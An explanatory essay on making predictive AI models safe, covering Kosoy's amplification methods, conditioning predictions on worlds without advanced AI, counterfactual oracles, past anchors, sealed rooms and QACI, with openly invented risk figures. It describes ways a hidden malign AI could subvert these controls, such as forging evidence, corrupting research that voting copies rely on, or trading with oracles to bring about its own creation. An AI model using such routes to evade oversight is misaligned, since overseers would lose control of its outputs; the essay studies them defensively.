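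Ordinary mistakes are easier to deal with than deliberate ones because they have no purpose. More data makes them rarer, and a second copy will often give a different answer. They are also as likely to occur in a step that somebody checks as in one that nobody does. A malign hypothesis fits any amount of past data, and it can limit its bad predictions to steps that nobody will check. Tests showing that ordinary errors fade from one training round to the next are therefore weak evidence that deliberate corruption would fade too.

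One commenter on LessWrong proposed replacing repeated training with one very large amplification step, using enough copies of the model to do all the work at once. If each distillation kept 99% of the model's reliability, ten rounds would keep only about 90%. Another commenter replied that repetition may help, because amplification might pull models that start out slightly wrong towards the same good result. A single step gives up that correction and doesn't reduce the leakage from thousands of separate predictions, but it keeps the amplified answers from becoming training data for another round of amplification.

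## Combining the methods and restricting the predicted world

Kosoy ended her list by suggesting that developers combine all four methods. The model would predict an organization whose members decide at every point which method to use next. They would divide the work where they can and use the other methods for the rest. They would also study when dangerous AI is likely to appear, and adjust the balance between subjective and objective time as they learn more.

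Her two-sentence description doesn't explain how these choices would take effect. One simple way is to let each member submit either a report or a request, such as "give this task to 300 copies for a day each". Ordinary software then carries out the request and passes the results to a new prediction of the same member.

### One project, four methods

Suppose such an organization works on the mathematician's conjecture. The takeover rate is 0.1% a year at the anchor, and forecasts say it will average 0.2% over the next six months and 1% over the next two years. There is also a 0.01% chance that a malign AI already controls her output whenever a prediction starts. These figures are all invented. The copy at the top might plan the work like this:

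1. **Special cases.** The conjecture makes a definite claim about each of 300 small cases. Each takes a day to test and none depends on the others, so she gives them to 300 copies.
2. **A new definition.** The results suggest a new definition. Somebody has to work with it for months to find out whether it is the right one, and much of what she learns will be hard to write down. This calls for objective time. She asks for six months, because two years would carry a risk of about 2%.
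3. **The theory.** This takes about two years, but the partial results are lemmas that fit easily into notes. She asks for 100 weekly cycles.
4. **A missing lemma.** The last gap needs one good idea, which would come to her in about one week in fifty. Failed attempts teach her little, so she selects for success.

| Part | Method | AI in control from the start | AI takes over during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
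| Special cases | Parallelization | 3.0% | 0.08% |
| New definition | Objective time | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Theory | Subjective time | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Missing lemma | Probability | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The risks add up to almost 5%, and most of that comes from the number of separate starts. She can reduce the total to about 0.5% with three changes. Three copies can test each special case and go with the majority, a computer can check a formal proof of the missing lemma, and month-long cycles would need 23 starts instead of 100.

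These precautions matter more for a similarly structured project whose result nobody can check, such as designing a safe AI system, than for proving a conjecture, where a computer could check the final proof.

### When the members who choose are compromised

Besides the harm that corrupt reports do to the work that relies on them, a corrupt request can raise the risk of everything that follows. A copy under a malign AI's control could ask for thirty years of objective time instead of six months, or select for success at something no person can do, in which case an AI almost certainly wrote the result. If the project needs 50 such decisions and each has a 0.01% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 0.5%, which would double the risk of the improved plan.

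Decisions are easier to protect than reports because a decision has only a few options. Three independent copies can vote on them, and the majority choice is used. Developers can also set limits that no member can change, such as the latest date a prediction may reach and the lowest success rate at which anyone may select. Real people could approve the rare big decisions, such as moving the anchor.

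These protections fail if the members are honest but misinformed. All three voters would read the same research on AI timelines, so an AI that corrupted this research could get them to vote for a date that suits it. Real forecasters in the present could supply the timelines instead, but the organization would then lose some of its ability to adapt.

Hubinger and colleagues object on more basic grounds to most schemes in which predictions build on one another, because research that appears overnight can raise the probability the model assigns to a malign AI having produced it. They prefer to run many separate predictions, each from a situation that is fairly likely by itself. In the mathematician's project, that would allow the 300 special cases but not the cycles, unless the model's predictions are unaffected by how unlikely her notes are.

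### Asking for a world without advanced AI

All these risks come from AIs in the predicted world, so developers could try to predict a world without those AIs. Hubinger and colleagues list events that would slow AI down, including a disaster that destroys chip factories, a sharp rise in the price of computing power, and a solar flare. They also consider a nuclear war that enough AI safety researchers survive to continue their work. Developers can use any such event that is reasonably likely according to the model, even if nobody wants it to happen.

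As with the alarm button, developers can condition only on observations, not directly on facts. They can ask for a world whose newspapers report that the chip factories have been destroyed, but a powerful AI could have forged the reports.

The probability of a hidden AI is A = a / (a + (1 − a) × q), the same formula as for impressive documents. Here a is the probability the model assigns to a hidden malign AI that would fake the evidence, and q is the probability that the evidence would appear without such an AI.

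If r is the risk that a new AI takes over later in a world where the condition really holds, the total risk is A + (1 − A) × r. With a at 0.1% and ten years of objective time, some invented conditions compare as follows:

| Condition | Chance without a hidden AI (q) | Later takeover risk (r) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| A long slump in chip investment | 5% | 2% | 4% |
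| A war that destroys most advanced chip factories | 0.5% | 0.2% | 17% |
| No working chip factory anywhere for ten years | 0.01% | 0.01% | 91% |

The slump more than halves the risk. The two stronger conditions do more to prevent a new AI, but they are so unlikely that a hidden AI becomes a serious explanation for them. If only one hidden AI in a hundred would fake the evidence, a falls to 0.001% and the war becomes the best option, with a total risk of about 0.4%. The last condition still has a risk of about 9%.

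The relevant q is the model's own estimate. Developers might think a nuclear war fairly likely, while the model, based on its information about international politics, assigns it a probability close to zero. For predictions about the future, Hubinger and colleagues suggest first obtaining the model's probabilities. Obtaining them is much harder when developers want the model to predict an alternative version of the present.

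A world without advanced AI is also less useful to predict. After a nuclear war, for example, the mathematician would have fewer colleagues and more urgent things to do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that a world without advanced AI might still produce good alignment research, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying advanced AI, because nobody there would face that problem. It is unclear which systems the condition should exclude, since plenty of ordinary software makes predictions. People in that world would also have strong reasons to build a predictor if they could.

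Developers could instead ask for a world in which any advanced AI is likely to be safe, for example because every laboratory uses a method the developers trust. But if they knew of such a method, they might as well use it themselves. Hubinger and colleagues see this condition mostly as a backup, in case the model predicts AIs despite the other conditions. It can backfire if the model is certain that the method doesn't work, because reports of its success would then suggest a mistake or manipulation.

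### Answers that nobody reads

A less drastic condition leaves AI in the predicted world and changes only what happens to the model's answer. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will ever read what it says. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, developers train such an oracle by hiding a small random share of its answers until the outcomes are known, and training only on those cases. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for self-fulfilling answers.

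This training is slow and expensive, and information can leak. If people can't see the answer to an important question, they will probably ask it again in different words. The second answer then influences events, including those that determine the model's score on the first. A similar problem arises when two laboratories each have an oracle. Each oracle predicts chip prices as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's, so the two together can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

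The random choice also helps explain why people would ignore the model's answer. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model predicting a world in which they do might infer that an AI has already taken over. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the users actually commit to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. The model can then explain the ignored answer by chance, which no AI can influence if the generator is truly random. But the model has only evidence of the result, so it may still treat a hacked generator as possible.

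*Contest*, an online competition that offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such an oracle, warned that an answer may mean little to us because it concerns a world we don't live in. One entry put such answers to good use by asking the oracle to predict a message that people would write to their past selves if it stayed silent. They would spend a week learning what they could, then write the most useful message they could. This is amplification by one week of objective time, and it includes that week's news.

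The entrant also saw that a hostile AI appearing during the week could write the message, and that a chain of overlapping predictions could carry messages back from much later AIs. The discussion under the entry produced a remedy for the chain, though not for an AI that appears within the week. Whenever an answer stays hidden, the users stop consulting oracles for the period the prediction covers, in this case a week. The oracle always predicts a world in which its answer stayed hidden, so the people in that world have no later predictions to pass on. Real users rarely have to wait, because they rarely hide an answer.

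All this assumes that the oracle has no wider goals. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* considers oracles that care about their rewards and can cooperate with one another and with a future hostile AI. That AI could promise to reward them if their answers help create it, and it could probably check whether they did. Whether the oracles would accept depends on how they make decisions and what their developers reward. A faithful imitator of the mathematician would have no reason to accept, which is one advantage of imitation over training for reward.

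### An anchor in the past

Developers could also start the prediction in a year before anybody had built a dangerous AI. A model that assigns a 0.1% chance to a hidden AI existing in 2026 might assign one chance in a billion in 1996. With that starting date, even objective time looks fairly safe, because the mathematician could work continuously for twenty years, from 1996 to 2016, with almost no chance of an AI taking over her work.

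Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Developers can train the model only on old text and have it predict the years between the end of that text and the present, which means giving up a great deal of data. Or they can train it on everything and have it predict an alternative past. The training data then includes what really happened in those years, so the model has to disregard much of what it learned. Hubinger and colleagues consider the second way very promising if models generalize well enough, because it could allow very long stretches of research.

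If the users set the prediction in 1996, a mathematician who is 45 in 2026 would be only 15, and not yet the person they trust. Her question may also depend on results from 2020. The users could put those papers on her desk in 1996, but papers from the future are much less likely than one in a billion. The model may then treat the text as fiction, or as evidence that a superintelligence is manipulating the past. So the low starting risk is useful only if she can do without later knowledge, or if the model doesn't treat what the users give her as evidence.

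Even if a model is trained only on old text, its predictions can reflect one fact about later years, that somebody built the model. They might then give more probability to histories that lead to its creation, possibly earlier than the real date. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because predicted worlds that contain predictors can produce self-fulfilling predictions.

Kosoy recommends moving the anchor forward so that predicted users can benefit from better defences. Suppose the takeover rate is 2% a year now, will average 3% over the next five years, and will then fall to 0.1%. Thirty years of cycles from the present anchor have a leakage of 45%. Moving the anchor forward by five years first lowers the total to about 16%, nearly all of it from those five years. An anchor in 1996 avoids those years but fails if the model treats the setup as evidence of manipulation, so it is the better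 choice only if the chance of that is below about 16%.

The choice of anchor also depends on the subject of the research. A past anchor suits an old conjecture that people could have solved with the mathematics of the time, but it suits research on the AI systems of 2026 poorly, since the predicted researchers would have no such systems to study. For that research, moving the anchor forward makes more sense, provided the defences improve faster than the attackers.

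### A sealed room

The mathematician could also spend each cycle in a room with a library and a computer but no connection to the outside. This protects her from an AI that tries to reach her during the week, but she loses her colleagues and anything not already in the library. That is bearable for a week, but after ten years alone she might no longer be someone the users would trust. This condition therefore suits repeated cycles much better than objective time.

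Users can also make this condition true by having the real mathematician book such a room and work in it for several weeks. This gives the model examples of how she behaves there and makes another such week quite likely, so the condition gives the model little evidence of a hidden AI. Users can't safely do this for a condition such as nuclear war. Conditions that people can arrange in reality should generally be much safer to ask for than conditions that would have to occur by coincidence.

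A room can't remove an AI that was already there, for example in the software on her computer. If the room blocks 95% of the takeovers that would otherwise happen during a cycle, and these happen at a rate of 2% a year, the leakage from them over thirty years falls from 45% to 3%. But the room doesn't reduce the risk that a cycle begins with an AI in control, which at 0.01% per start adds up to a 14% chance of at least one such start in 1,500 weekly cycles. An AI could also change her notes after they leave the room, so developers would want the model to predict what is on her desk rather than what somebody later receives by email.

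### A person outside the world, or inside a fixed interval

An older proposal goes further and removes the outside world entirely. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wanted to specify a goal for an AI without listing what people value. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, developers write down a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain reflects for centuries on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever the brain concludes. Like the number of primes below some gigantic number, the conclusion is precisely defined but nobody can compute it exactly, so the AI would try to estimate it.

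No other AI exists in the specified environment, so none can take over during the centuries of reflection. But the scheme requires an accurate model of a brain, and it depends on a person staying sane and well-meaning throughout. Christiano didn't consider it an adequate solution, but he called it the first precise specification of a goal that doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

*An argument against indirect normativity* hints at another weakness in combining the scheme with "basilisks", ideas that harm the people who think them through. It doesn't explain the problem, which presumably involves blackmail. Somebody who reflects for centuries might work out what a distant AI would threaten to do and change her conclusion to avoid it.

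Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, avoids the need to specify an artificial environment. Leake and Persson, in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, set out the mathematics. In outline, it works like this:

1. A computer generates a gigabyte of random data, called the question, and shows it to the user.
2. The user spends a fixed period producing an answer and saves it.
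3. The AI's goal refers to the answer she would have given if the question had been different text, such as a request to say what the AI should aim for.
4. She can reply with a mathematical expression that asks for the same period again, with her notes as the new question.

The random data only marks the place and time, because the same gigabyte is very unlikely to occur anywhere else. The fourth step is almost the same as Kosoy's repeated cycles, with an anchor that is already in the past when the AI starts work. The AI can't change what really happened during that period, so it can't improve its score by influencing the real user.

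It does have to consider millions of alternative versions of the period. One reader objected that somebody in one of these versions might build a hostile AI that takes over the answer and tells the real AI what to maximize, which is a new form of Kosoy's problem. Leake suggested asking a thousand copies slight variations of each question and combining the replies, but accepted that a hostile AI might take over those copies too. Another reader doubted that the mathematics would pick out sensible alternatives, because each round of notes makes the situation stranger.

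Both proposals define a goal for an AI, so they also need an AI that reliably pursues a mathematically defined goal. Kosoy's methods need only a predictor, which makes them easier to build. With her methods, a mistake in the prediction gives people a bad document, whereas in the other two proposals it could give a powerful AI a bad goal.

### Is a restricted system worth using?

Hubinger and colleagues asked whether a safe predictor would be much harder to build than its rivals, and whether it would be as capable. In 2023, they were fairly hopeful on both questions. Developers already used most of their computing power to teach models to predict text, and later training seemed mainly to bring out abilities the models already had.

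This argument is weaker now that developers also train the leading models with rewards for correct answers. Models trained this way are no longer pure imitators, but a laboratory that gives up the rewards loses an important source of ability.

Even a perfect predictor of people has a limit, which Hubinger and colleagues put at what a group of very capable people could achieve in ideal circumstances over a reasonable period, perhaps five years. Beyond that, an AI becomes the most likely author of the output. They hope this is enough to work out how to make the next, more capable systems safe. To avoid needless risk, they suggest trying less and less likely conditions in turn and stopping as soon as the output no longer improves.

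The restrictions also require more computation. If the model writes out the mathematician's thoughts at the speed of speech, one 40-hour week takes about 360,000 words, and 500 weeks take 180 million. If three copies each do all the work, the total triples. A rival system that searches for the proof directly might need a tiny fraction of that, and a computer can check its proof just as easily. There would be little reason to use the restricted system for problems like the conjecture.

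It has an advantage when people can't check an answer and have to rely on who wrote it, as with the design of a safe AI system or advice on how to govern one. But many of these questions are about present-day AI, so a past anchor or a world without AI removes more useful knowledge for them than for other questions. A sealed room and short cycles keep most of that knowledge, so they are the most practical of these restrictions.

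Less restricted systems also make the restricted one less safe. Hubinger and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what other laboratories have built could by itself lead the model to assign a fairly high probability to a hidden AI. In the mathematician's project, this probability was 0.01% for each start, which added up to a risk of about 0.2% over 23 month-long cycles. If it rises to 1%, there is a 21% chance that a malign AI controls at least one of those cycles from the beginning.
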